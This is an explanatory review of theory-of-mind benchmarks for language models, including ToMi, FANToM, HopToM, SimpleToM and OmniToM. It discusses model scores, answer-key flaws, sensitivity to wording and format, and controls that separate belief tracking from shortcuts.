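This difference also makes the human score hard to use as a target. A person had to get three answers right, and a model about eleven, because the yes-or-no questions cover every character. A model with a 97% chance of answering each of eleven questions correctly would score about 72% on "All" if its mistakes were independent. The human score also comes from only 32 sets, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 95%.

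Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, think the "All" score measures a separate ability: staying consistent across questions about the same situation. They think this is closer to reasoning about beliefs than state tracking is. However, they give 87.5% as the human average per question, but that figure is the human "All" score. Their own system's 80.0% is an average per question, so the system was further behind people than their comparison suggests.

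Models scored much higher on FANToM in a June 2026 re-run, which used 174 of the 870 question sets and a language model as the grader in place of the original automatic scoring. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4% on "All", and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored above 60%. GPT-4 had scored 12.3% three years earlier. The newer models still did better on the two-option belief question than on the lists.

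Some of the remaining mistakes were failures to track who was present. In one conversation, Josue describes volunteering in a village in Ecuador before Nathaniel joins, but Claude Opus 4.8 treated Nathaniel as knowing about it. GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake and left out someone who had been there, apparently because nothing in the conversation explicitly confirmed that he had taken the information in.

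In at least one case the answer key is doubtful. Collin explains a family tradition while Elena is present, and Elena leaves. Nina then enters and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the key, Collin believes that Nina doesn't know the tradition. The model answered that he believes she does, which seems at least as reasonable because he has apparently mistaken her for Elena.

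### Scores of recent models

The broadest recent test is by Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *CogToM*. It has more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English, covering 46 kinds of task from psychology. The researchers gave it to 22 models and asked each question five times with the options in different orders. Llama-2 models from 2023 scored 45–55%, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, both from late 2025, scored above 80%. (GPT-5.1 also wrote most of the questions, which human annotators then checked, so it may have had a slight advantage.)

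On the kinds of task used in earlier benchmarks, average accuracy per question across all 22 models clustered at 90–100%. Accuracy was still about 15 percentage points lower on second-order false-belief tasks than on first-order ones.

The models did worse on tasks that look more basic. The median score on perception tasks, such as working out what a scene looks like to someone else, was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The human annotators agreed with each other on all of these questions. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on a task about hidden emotions but only 62% on the See-Know Task, which tests understanding of the link between seeing something and knowing it, a skill children master early. This makes high false-belief scores harder to take at face value, since working out what Sally believes should start with what she saw. But Tong and colleagues had to turn visual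 tasks into written descriptions, which may account for some of the difficulty.

Yi and colleagues left ToMi out of their experiments because earlier studies had reported near-perfect scores on such tests with chain of thought alone. In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) asked models only to pick an option and found much lower scores. On 254 ToMi questions with two options each, GPT-5.6-Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model, scored 70.9%, and GPT-3.5, from 2023, scored 72.4%. One explanation is that ToMi is easy for models that can write out the events first but fairly hard for models that have to answer at once.

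The GPT-3.5 figure is strange, though, because the model came last in a later test. *MuSeToM* (Chan, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on whether a new observation should change a character's mind, and GPT-3.5 scored 44.8%. The test also shows that a model's accuracy can differ between two questions about the same belief. In one story, the barista Noor believes she is using oat milk. She should change her mind if the foam tastes of almonds, but an almond-milk carton nearby isn't enough. Kimi-K2-Thinking, a 2025 model, was right 67.4% of the time about whether the belief should change and 75.4% of the time about what the character would end up believing. The second question had more options, so guessing can't explain the higher score.

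The newest models with published scores appear to be the four that You and colleagues tested in September 2026. They used Hi-ToM and a new benchmark of their own, HopToM, in which every main question has full effective order: each layer of "thinks" depends on a different event. These are the scores with chain of thought:

| Model | Hi-ToM, all questions | HopToM, first-order | HopToM, second-order | HopToM, fourth-order |
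|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 80.3% | 94% | 58% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.8% | 93% | 59% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6% | 98% | 63% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.5% | 76% | 68% | 23% |

The Hi-ToM scores are better than they look, because the conflicts in its answer key limit a consistent respondent to 88.5%.

On HopToM, three of the four models answer nearly all first-order questions correctly, but accuracy drops sharply at higher orders. When the models could think at length before answering, their average on fourth-order questions rose from 39% to 60.5%. Twenty human participants who couldn't reread the stories got 58.3% of first-order questions right and 6.7% of fourth-order ones. A low fourth-order score therefore doesn't put a model below human level, at least under those conditions.

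Except for the FANToM re-run, all of these 2026 scores are averages over separate questions, so they don't show how often a model answered every question about a story correctly.

### What a correct answer rules out

A correct answer rules out every method that would have given a different answer to the same question. For example, "Sally will look in the fridge" rules out reporting where the milk really is, but not naming the first location in the story or the last one before someone left.

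A model that dropped a layer or two of "thinks" from a nested question would often still name the right container. You et al. checked how often the correct answer to a Hi-ToM question is also the answer to a simpler one, either a question with fewer layers or the plain question of where the object is. The answers matched for 67% of second-order questions and 85% of fourth-order questions.

Asking several questions about one story rules out many more shortcuts than asking one. A model that only reports reality gets an answer wrong as soon as one character has a false belief, and Algorithm 1 fails most of the ToMi stories. A model that got nearly every ToMi story right, including those with false beliefs, would have to be using information about who was where. That would be a substantial finding, but it wouldn't show whether the model tracks beliefs or follows a longer list of rules. A joint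 score should also be compared with the score of character-blind rules on the same stories. These rules score 36.5% on ToMi, so a joint accuracy of 40% shows very little.

Joint scoring can't repair a story in which everyone's beliefs come right by the end. Suppose Sally exits, Anne moves the milk to the pantry, and Sally returns while Anne is still there. If the containers are transparent, the six answers are:

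- Where was the milk in the beginning? Fridge.
- Where is it really? Pantry.
- Where will Sally look? Pantry.
- Where will Anne look? Pantry.
- Where does Anne think Sally will look? Pantry.
- Where does Sally think Anne will look? Pantry.

A model that never registered Sally's absence would answer all six questions correctly, and the story would count towards its joint accuracy. Only an intermediate probe would reveal the mistake. More questions about the end of the story, even with a third or fourth layer of "thinks", wouldn't help, because the answer would always be "pantry".

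## How much do scores depend on wording and answer format?

In a 2023 test, GPT-4 correctly answered 97.5% of belief questions about standard Sally–Anne stories, but none when the containers were transparent. Researchers disagree about what a drop like this means. The model may have only recognised a familiar story, or the new story may have been harder for some reason that has little to do with beliefs. A model can also fail a question because it doesn't give its answer in the required format.

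### How the dispute began

The dispute started with *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023), which tested several OpenAI models on 40 new false-belief stories. Half followed the Sally–Anne pattern. In one, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves it to a box. The other half used the unexpected contents task, another classic test for children, in which a container's label doesn't match its contents. In one of these, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label, but she can't see inside. The model then continues a sentence such as "She believes that the bag is full of", and the correct word is "chocolate".

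Davinci-002, a model from January 2022, solved 70% of the tasks, and its successor, davinci-003, solved 90%. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of training on language, which often describes people with differing beliefs.

Later the same month, Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes to two of the stories and tried them on the best of Kosinski's models. Each change should remove the false belief, or at least the reason for it. The model mostly gave the old answer anyway:

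| Change to the story | What the character should believe | Model's answer (probability) |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | Chocolate (95%) |
| Sam can't read | Nothing definite | Chocolate (98%) |
| A friend Sam trusts has told her what is inside | Popcorn | Chocolate (97%) |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | Chocolate (87%) |
| The cat's containers are transparent | Box | Chest, which replaces the basket (94%) |
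| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | Box | Basket (97%) |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | Box | Basket (97%) |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Box | Basket (99%) |

Ullman argued that failures like these should outweigh a high average. If a machine gets 100 small multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, we should suspect that it has memorised answers rather than give it a mark of 99%.

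Kosinski replied that Ullman had picked two of the 40 tasks, and that a handful of failures can't show how often a model fails. This is a fair defense of the claim that the model solved some tasks by tracking beliefs, but it does little to support the claim that the model has a general ability to do so, because such an ability shouldn't disappear when a bag becomes transparent.

Some of Ullman's stories are less clear-cut than the table suggests. The altered cat stories keep a sentence from the original: "He doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away." Strictly, this describes the past, not where John can now see the cat, but a reader could easily take it as a hint that John is wrong. However, Ullman found that the errors with transparent containers persisted when John looked carefully around the room.

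### A wider test and a stricter one

In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) expanded Ullman's examples into a larger dataset by applying the same changes to as many of Kosinski's stories as they could. They wanted to know whether language models were relying on hints, like Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle hints from its owner.

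GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the standard cat-type stories and 83.3% when someone told the character about the move. It scored 68.8% when the question was about the person who moved the object, and 0% both when the containers were transparent and when the object was on them instead of in them. The much older davinci-002 had scored 93.8%, 66.7% and 71.4% on these last three changes, respectively. The percentages are rough because each category had only about 15 stories.

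The newer model, GPT-4, did better than the older one on the standard stories and worse on most of the altered ones. A model that went from usually naming the object's real location to usually naming its old one would show this pattern without getting any better at tracking beliefs. But GPT-4 can't have named the old location every time, or it would have failed the stories in which someone tells the character about the move.

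Kosinski made the original test much stricter in the revised version of the paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*. Each task now has eight stories. One is the false-belief story, and three are true-belief controls that change it as little as possible. In the controls, Sam opens the bag and looks inside, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains. The other four are the same stories with "popcorn" and "chocolate" swapped. For each story, the model completes one sentence about the facts and one about the character's belief, and it has to get all 16 right to solve the task. Guessing between two words each time would solve about one task in 65,000.

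| Model | Original test | Revised test with controls |
|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 (January 2022) | 70% | 5% |
| davinci-003 (November 2022) | 90% | 20% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 95% | 75% |

Rewording the false-belief stories to remove confounds lowered davinci-003's score by 30 points, and adding true-belief controls lowered it by another 40. So at least for that model, the original score of 90% was a poor measure of whether it could tell a false belief from a true one.

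Kosinski compares GPT-4's score of 75% with the performance of six-year-old children. The comparison is loose because the children's average comes from the meta-analysis of 178 studies mentioned earlier, whose participants did other versions of the task, and because the models were scored more strictly than children usually are.

GPT-4 solved 75% of Kosinski's tasks and none of Shapira and colleagues' transparent-container tasks. These results can both be right because in Kosinski's controls Sam opens the bag and looks inside, while with a transparent bag the reader has to work out that she can see the popcorn.

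### What else the changes alter

Ullman assumed that people would find the altered stories easy. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, tested this assumption on 757 people. The GPT models did poorly, as in the earlier studies, but people also failed on half of the alterations.

This weakens the argument that a failure shows a lack of theory of mind, since the people presumably had it. But Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) point out in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that the models did significantly worse than people on these stories.

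Hu and colleagues, one of whom devised the original alterations, argue that altered stories often test more than theory of mind. With the transparent bag, a model must also infer that Sam can see the popcorn through the plastic. Other changes add characters, unfamiliar words or more text. Hu and colleagues call these extra requirements auxiliary demands. A model that fails because it can't handle transparency has a real limitation, but not necessarily in reasoning about minds. Kosinski had made the same point about davinci-003.

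Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested this explanation directly. They took 14 stories with a transparent container and added one missing inference at a time, to see which addition would help. In their example, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", and the model has to choose which of the two she loves eating. GPT-4's accuracy was as follows:

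| Wording | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
| The container is transparent, and anyone can see inside it | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| … and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| … and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| … and recognises what is inside | 90% |

Explaining what "transparent" means made no difference, which counts against the idea that GPT-4 just didn't understand the word. Stating that Anna recognises the contents helped most. The two sentences about recognising are almost identical, so the extra length can't explain a jump from 27% to 90%.

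Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, take this as evidence that many of the errors come from a model's limited knowledge of the world rather than a failure to represent beliefs. The result seems to fit that reading only partly, because the sentence that worked was about what Anna knows after looking, not about plastic or light. Working out what someone knows from what they have seen is a basic part of theory of mind. GPT-4 could evidently use Anna's knowledge once the text stated it, but often failed to infer it.

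Hu and colleagues also raise a problem with turning acted-out tests into text. A child who watches Sam pick up a clear bag can ignore the label, but a reader may assume that every detail in a written story matters because somebody chose to include it. If the story adds that Sam can't smell or taste what is in the bag, which would be too obvious to mention in real life, a reader could infer that Sam has to rely on the label even though the bag is clear.

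Shapira and colleagues offer similar explanations for their results. People seldom write stories in which everyone knows the truth and nothing surprising happens, so a model trained on their writing may be biased towards the surprising ending. Models trained to be helpful may also treat every detail in a prompt as relevant, including a label that no longer matters. These explanations are plausible but largely untested. One way to test them is to give people exactly the same text, as Strachan and colleagues did, because any misleading emphasis in the wording should affect people too.

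### Training on the failures

A published failure doesn't stay useful for long if developers can train on it. Hu and colleagues use the term "training away" for updating a model on the specific examples it got wrong, so that it passes them without any change in how it solves such problems. They compare this to a multiplication program that looks up answers in a table. Whenever someone finds a mistake, the program adds the correct answer to its table, so it makes fewer mistakes over time but still only looks up answers.

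Ullman was already worried about this in 2023 and chose not to publish a systematic generator of altered stories, partly because a model could learn from its output. In a footnote, Ullman apologises to future researchers for the examples the paper did include.

Companies rarely disclose their training data, so it is hard to know how often models train on published test examples. Any such training had not fixed the problem by the autumn of 2023, when Strachan and colleagues found GPT models still failing Ullman's altered stories more than seven months after their publication. Models released since then have had far more opportunity to learn from these examples, so a high score on the transparent-bag stories is weaker evidence of theory of mind today than it would have been in 2023. Hu and colleagues recommend testing models that anyone can download, since these stay fixed after release.

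Writing new stories only partly solves the problem of memorisation. Kosinski's assistant wrote the original stories in August 2021, and the models' training data ended the following month. The models can't have memorised those exact stories, but they had probably seen many others with the same structure. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) call for tasks with "radically different patterns", not just new names and objects, in their letter responding to Kosinski, *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*

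Pang and colleagues also suggest that if a model attributes false beliefs to characters who have none, as with the transparent bag, this would indicate that its developers explicitly trained it on theory-of-mind tasks. Such training could explain the mistake, but so could ordinary training on stories with surprising endings.

### Three meanings of "following the format"

Critics often say that a model has learned the format of a test and not the ability behind it. This can mean quite different things:

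- **Story pattern:** the model recognises a familiar kind of story and gives its usual answer.
- **Answer options:** the model gets questions right because of how the correct answers are distributed or worded.
- **Required output:** the model gets questions wrong because it doesn't respond in the form that the scoring expects.

A familiar story pattern or a lopsided set of answers can make a score too high. An awkward output requirement makes it too low.

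### Recognising a familiar story

Ullman's question about Mark is good evidence for pattern recognition because it requires no extra physical reasoning. Mark moved the cat to the box himself, yet when asked where he thinks it is, the model gave "basket" a 99% probability. GPT-4's 20% score in Pi and colleagues' test also fits. Guessing between two options would score about 50%, so GPT-4 was probably choosing the answer on the label most of the time, as if the container were still opaque.

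Shapira and colleagues looked for the same effect by comparing datasets. They turned 30 ToMi stories into sentence-completion tasks to match the format of Kosinski's original test. GPT-4 scored 87% on Kosinski's stories but 52% on the ToMi questions, even with second-order questions excluded. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 was recognising the Sally–Anne pattern, which ToMi's shuffled events disrupt. Some of the gap may arise because ToMi's stories often omit which room a container is in.

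A single verb can also act as a cue. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, studied 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They used 12 scenarios in 16 versions each. Half of the versions had a true belief and half a false one, and the last sentence was either of the form "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the". For each version they calculated

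log odds = log P(start) − log P(end)

where P(start) is the probability the model gives to the object's original location as the next word, and P(end) is the probability it gives to the new one. A positive value means that the model favours the original location, which is correct if the character missed the move.

Models tended to favour the original location more after "thinks" than after "looks for". So did people, whose odds of choosing it were about 2.8 times as high after "thinks". One possible reason is that writers often use "thinks" when someone is mistaken, so "John thinks the book is in the box" slightly suggests that it isn't.

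Favouring the original location raises a model's accuracy on false-belief stories and lowers it on true-belief ones. On a test with only false-belief stories, the word "thinks" would therefore raise a model's score even if the model tracked no beliefs.

The verb affected people's answers about as much as a typical model's. Whether the character saw the move affected people's answers much more than those of any of the 41 models. People were right 82.7% of the time, the best models 74.5%, and the average model 56.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. These were fairly small models that had to respond immediately, so their scores are weak evidence about the strongest systems.

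### Exploiting the answers

Strachan and colleagues found a score on a faux pas test that was too high because the correct answer to the key question is "no" for every story. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa calls them horrible. The key question is whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new.

Meta's LLaMA2-70B got a perfect score in all but one run and outperformed people, although it was the weakest model on most of the other tests. The researchers then wrote new stories in three versions, in which the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know, suggested that the speaker did know, or suggested neither. People and GPT-4 changed their answers accordingly. LLaMA2-70B didn't clearly distinguish the neutral version from the one that implied knowledge, so its perfect scores may have come largely from a tendency to answer that people didn't know.

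Yes-or-no questions can have the same problem when one answer is much more common. ExploreToM mixes them with questions that ask for an object, container or room. Suppose that in a test like this, "yes" is the correct answer to 22% of all questions and "no" to 4%. A model that always answers "yes" would get 85% of the yes-or-no questions right without reading the stories. The average over the whole test would partly hide this, but separate scores for questions where "yes" is correct and questions where "no" is correct would show it.

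The content of the options can also help a model answer correctly. In an example from Hu and colleagues, Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen, and Sally then moves it to the bedroom. A model might answer that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually there. Swapping the two rooms would reveal this.

### Failing because of the required output

GPT-4 scored well below people on the faux pas test, but rarely because it thought the speaker knew the fact that made the remark offensive. Only two of 349 responses from the GPT models claimed this. Most of the errors were statements that the story didn't give enough information.

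When Strachan and colleagues asked instead whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every question right. Later stories, each with three versions, showed that it wasn't just answering "didn't know" every time. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 could make the inference but was too cautious to commit to it. Strictly speaking, its original answer wasn't unreasonable, since the story doesn't rule out that Lisa was rude on purpose.

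A free answer lets a model hedge, and the scoring treats the hedge as an error. A format close to multiple choice discourages hedging, but it also allows lucky guesses and may suggest an answer the model wouldn't have produced by itself.

Kosinski used sentence completion to avoid some of this. The first word was normally enough to show the answer, which helped with hundreds of thousands of responses to mark. Even so, models sometimes completed a sentence about a container with "valuable evidence" when the expected answer was "bullets" or "pills". Kosinski counted most such responses as wrong and acknowledged that this probably made the scores a little too low.

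In Trott and colleagues' study, the 21 instruction-tuned models averaged 59.4% when they continued the story and 62% when they answered a question about it. The best models didn't improve with the question, and the highest score came from continuing the story. The question version also used the special formatting used in each model's training, so the small gain may not be due to the question itself.

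Shapira and colleagues compared three ways of getting an answer: taking the option the model gives the highest probability, asking it to choose a lettered option, and asking it to reason step by step first. They used ToMi and SocialIQa, a set of questions about motives and reactions in everyday situations.

| | Most probable option | Multiple choice | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQa, davinci-003 | 55% | 60% | 68% |
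| SocialIQa, GPT-4 | – | 79% | 72% |
| ToMi, davinci-003 | 67% | 67% | 71% |
| ToMi, GPT-4 | – | 70% | 73% |

No format was consistently best. Compared with multiple choice, step-by-step reasoning raised davinci-003's score on SocialIQa by 8 points but lowered GPT-4's by 7. The differences of three or four points on ToMi could be due to chance, given the sample of 400 questions.

These effects are big enough to change the ranking of two similar models but far too small to explain GPT-4's fall from 97.5% to 0% on transparent containers, especially since Shapira and colleagues used multiple choice for both kinds of story.

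### Controls that separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts a different response to a change in the test, so suitable controls can tell them apart.

| Control | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| A matched true-belief story that differs in one fact | The model recognises the story and gives the false-belief answer regardless |
| The same story with the two objects or places swapped | The model prefers a particular word, or the more usual place for an object |
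| The same options in a different order | The model prefers the first option, or a particular letter |
| Equal numbers of each correct answer, scored separately | The model has a habit of answering "yes", "no" or "didn't know" |
| The same item as a question, a completion and a choice | The model can produce the answer in one form but not another |
| An added sentence that supplies one inference | The model fails at that inference, and not at the rest of the story |
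| People reading exactly the same text | The wording is misleading or the story is hard for everyone |

How researchers combine the results matters as much as which controls they use. CogToM, for example, presents the options in five orders, and averaging the answers stops a preference for one position from distorting the overall score. Counting only the questions a model gets right in all five orders would show how many of its correct answers depended on the order. Kosinski's rule that a model must pass all eight stories works the same way.

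The strict rule has the same drawback as FANToM's "All" score, because small, scattered errors add up. A model that errs at random on 2% of the sentences would fail about 28% of Kosinski's tasks. A task score of 75% could therefore come from occasional random errors across all the tasks or from consistent failure on a quarter of them. Publishing a separate score for each control would help distinguish the two.

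Small accidental changes to a prompt can also affect the answer. In a second prompt for the transparent-bag story, Ullman wrote that Sam is delighted to have found the bag, then had the model complete the sentence "She loves eating". The model gave the correct word, "popcorn", a probability of 58%, although it had given "chocolate" 95% when asked what she believed was in the bag. An earlier version of the paper had reported "chocolate" for both prompts. Ullman traced the difference to an extra space before one of the sentences, which made "chocolate" the more likely answer.

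## How can the steps between story and answer be tested?

To work out where Sally will look for the milk, a reader has to notice that she was out of the room when Anne moved it, conclude that she still thinks it is in the fridge, and predict her action from that belief. A question about where she will look tests all three steps at once. Researchers have also built tests that ask about the steps separately or have a model write out what every character believes.

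Tests of the intermediate steps can catch mistakes that a correct final answer hides. But each intermediate question needs its own answer key, and a model can get it right or wrong for reasons unrelated to beliefs, just as it can with a final-state question.

### Who saw what

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions to Beliefs*, took stories from ToMi and conversations from FANToM and recorded which characters perceived the information in each sentence. They called the new versions Percept-ToMi and Percept-FANToM. In one story, Ella and Lucas are in a cellar and Benjamin is on a porch. Ella and Lucas both perceive that boots are in the cellar cupboard. After Lucas leaves, only Ella perceives what happens there.

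The researchers gave eight models two tasks:

- **Perception:** the model lists who perceived each sentence. Its score is the share of sentences for which the list is right.
- **Perception to belief:** the model receives the story with the correct perceivers already filled in, and answers the original questions about beliefs.

On the first task, the models averaged 78.1% on ToMi and 92.6% on FANToM. On the second, they often failed when a character had a false belief, even though the prompt included who had seen what. Claude 3 Sonnet got 38% of ToMi's false-belief questions right, and Llama-3 70B got 32%. GPT-4o's "All" score on FANToM was 0.6%. Jung and colleagues concluded that the models were good at working out who saw what but bad at inferring beliefs from it.

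The perception scores are weaker evidence than they look, because they are averages over sentences. In a ten-sentence story, a model could score 90% and still get wrong who saw the object move, the one sentence the false belief depends on. ToMi's lower score may also come partly from a labeling convention. For a sentence such as "Ella likes the suit", the answer key lists only Ella as a perceiver, since she doesn't say it aloud, so a model that also lists anyone else in the room is marked wrong.

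On the second task, Llama-3 70B got 80% of false-belief questions and 45% of true-belief questions right with the plain story. With the perceivers added, it got 32% and 81%. (The two sets of scores may not cover exactly the same questions.) The added information seems to have pushed the model towards the object's real location, so the low false-belief score can't simply mean that it was unable to use perceptions. When a program deleted the sentences that the character hadn't perceived, the false-belief scores of all five models tested this way rose to 97–99%. The models may therefore have had trouble ignoring irrelevant text.

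### From belief to behaviour

A model that knows what someone believes may still fail to use it. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested this with 1,147 stories of two sentences each. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model then answers three questions:

- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (no)
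- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (pay)
- She paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (yes)

The stories never state what the character sees or believes, so the model has to infer that Mary can't see through the can. Language models wrote 3,600 stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that three human annotators all judged valid in every respect. They tested 21 models, including these:

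| Model | Aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 91.8% | 22.1% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |

Guessing would score 50% on each question. GPT-4o's 15.3% means it usually called Mary's purchase unreasonable, as if she knew what the reader knows. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings of this question on three strong models, and accuracy never rose above 30%.

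Reminding a model of its own answer about awareness sometimes helped a lot. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores from 67% to 97% on behaviour and from 25% to 84% on judgement. GPT-4o improved too, but reached only 42% on judgement. The reminder gives the model both the belief and a hint that the belief matters.

The awareness scores may overstate what the models can do. The character is unaware in every story, so the correct answer is always "no", as in the faux pas test on which LLaMA2-70B outperformed people. Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest Llama model tested, scored 91.8% on awareness, while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.1%. A habit of answering "no" would explain this better than an understanding of what Mary knows. The judgement scores can err in the other direction, because "reasonable" is always correct and a model that tends to disapprove of anything involving mouldy food will score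 below chance.

### Before and after a change of mind

SimpleToM's characters never learn anything new. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) instead introduces DToM-Track, a test built on conversations in which somebody changes their mind partway through. It has 5,794 questions with four options each.

A Llama model played both speakers in each conversation. Before every line, it wrote the speaker's thought, which the other speaker couldn't see. The researchers scheduled the changes of belief in advance. In one conversation, Alex wants to book a table for an anniversary dinner and assumes the restaurant takes same-day bookings. Ben, the manager, knows that it requires 24 hours' notice, and Alex finds this out at turn 4. Three kinds of question follow: what Alex believed before the change, what Alex believes after it, and when the belief changed.

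Nguyen and colleagues tested six models. The last row of the table is for more general questions, which ask what someone believed, wanted or felt at a given turn.

| Question | Average of six models | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 27.7% | 12.1% | 40.9% |
| After the change | 63.9% | 57.9% | 71.3% |
| When it changed | 67.5% | 47.2% | 76.1% |
| At a given turn | 50.1% | 35.6% | 65.5% |

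The models could usually identify what someone believed now, but on average they did barely better than guessing on what that person had believed before. Llama-3.1 8B scored only half of what guessing would get, so it was favoring a wrong option. That option was probably the new belief, which is one of the wrong options in Alex's case. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to recency bias in people, where the latest information displaces what came before.

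A more ordinary explanation is that the tested models may have seen only the spoken lines and not the private thoughts, which the paper doesn't make clear. In that case, the earlier belief would often be harder to find, because Alex might never have said it aloud. The new belief is easier to find because the researchers had speakers signal each change with phrases such as "Actually" or "I just realized". These phrases probably also help with the question of when the belief changed.

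The researchers used language models to check the questions and didn't test people on them, so it is hard to say how many of the 340 questions about earlier beliefs a careful reader would get right. The problem persists in larger models, as Nguyen and colleagues say, but Llama-3.3 70B scored more than three times as high as Llama-3.1 8B, and none of the six models tested was among the strongest available in 2026.

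### Writing out everyone's beliefs

In the tests above, the designers choose which step to ask about. In OmniToM, which Bawatneh and colleagues released in May 2026, the model instead writes out all the relevant beliefs in a story. The test uses 895 stories from ToMBench, including false-belief stories, hints, faux pas and attempts at persuasion. The reference lists contain 22,343 statements, about 25 per story. Bawatneh and colleagues call them all belief propositions, although a third are plain facts about the story.

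The test has two stages. In the first, extraction, the model reads a story and lists statements in the form (actor, belief, order). The actor is a character, or "world" for a fact that the narrator states. The order is 0 for facts and runs from 1 to 3 for beliefs. In the second stage, labelling, the model receives the reference list of statements and gives each one seven labels.

Here is part of the reference for a story in which Alice and Bob are in a room with an object in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the object to a safe:

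| Actor | Statement | Order | Truth | Access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | Alice moves the object to the safe | 0 | True | Private | Narration |
| Alice | The object is in the safe | 1 | True | Private | Perception |
| Bob | The object is in the box | 1 | False | Private | Perception |
| Alice | Bob thinks the object is in the box | 2 | True | Private | Inference |
| Bob | Alice thinks the object is in the box | 2 | False | Private | Inference |

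The full list has 21 lines for a story of four short sentences, yet it is less detailed than a table with a row for every event. Alice's beliefs include both "The object is in the box" and "The object is in the safe", with the first labeled as out of date, but the list doesn't record which event changed her mind.

#### Scoring the lists

Two lists can express the same belief in different words, so exact matching would be too strict. GPT-5 acts as the judge and decides which statements in the model's list match statements in the reference for the same actor. One statement can match two or three if it combines several beliefs. For each story, the score then comes from three formulas:

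- Precision: P = matched statements in the model's list / all statements in the model's list
- Recall: R = matched statements in the reference / all statements in the reference
- F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. The final score is the average F1 over all stories.

In one example, Xiao Hong wants a bigger office that her colleague Xiao Li occupies. The model lists six statements, and all six match the reference, so precision is 1. They cover five of the six reference statements, so recall is 5/6 and F1 is 91%. The model leaves out that the two are colleagues. Leaving out a belief about what Xiao Li might be persuaded to do would lower F1 by the same amount.

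The labelling stage is simpler to score, because a label is either the same as the reference or not. The best overall accuracy was 85.95%, by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows the range across ten models, and what a model would score by always giving the most common label:

| Label | What it records | Ten models | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | How deeply nested the belief is | 72–97% | 56% |
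| Truth status | True, false or unknown in the story | 66–87% | 79% |
| Knowledge access | Whether one person, some or all could know it | 56–75% | 50% |
| Representation | Stated or implied | 54–89% | 56% |
| Content type | About a location, an emotion, an intention and so on | 49–86% | 35% |
| Mental source | Seen, remembered, heard from someone, inferred and so on | 55–87% | 34% |
| Context | Deceptive, out of date, hypothetical or neutral | 75–93% | 92% |

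The context label shows why the last column matters, since always answering "neutral" scores 91.54% and the best model scored 92.97%. Across all seven labels, always giving the most common answer for each would score about 57%, not far below the weakest model, Llama-3.1 8B, at 62.66%. The facts also make the task easier, because any statement whose actor is "world" has order 0 and the source "narration". A model can therefore get the order and source right for a third of the list without reasoning about anyone's mind.

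The models did poorly on knowledge access, the label closest to the question of who saw what. Several almost never recognised knowledge that some characters share and others lack. Qwen3 32B labelled only 8% of those statements correctly, while Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 78% correctly. The categories are not easy for people either, as all three human annotators agreed on only 86% of the knowledge-access labels. Starting from labels that a model had already filled in may have raised their agreement.

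#### Beliefs and final answers

Bawatneh and colleagues also gave nine of the models ToMBench's original multiple-choice questions about the same stories.

| Model | Extraction F1 | Final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.63% | 80.67% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 58.03% | 53.95% |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 56.46% | 71.08% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.75% | 77.30% |
| Mistral-Large 123B | 53.53% | 73.50% |
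| Qwen3 32B | 51.63% | 69.96% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 47.12% | 71.28% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.70% | 63.31% |
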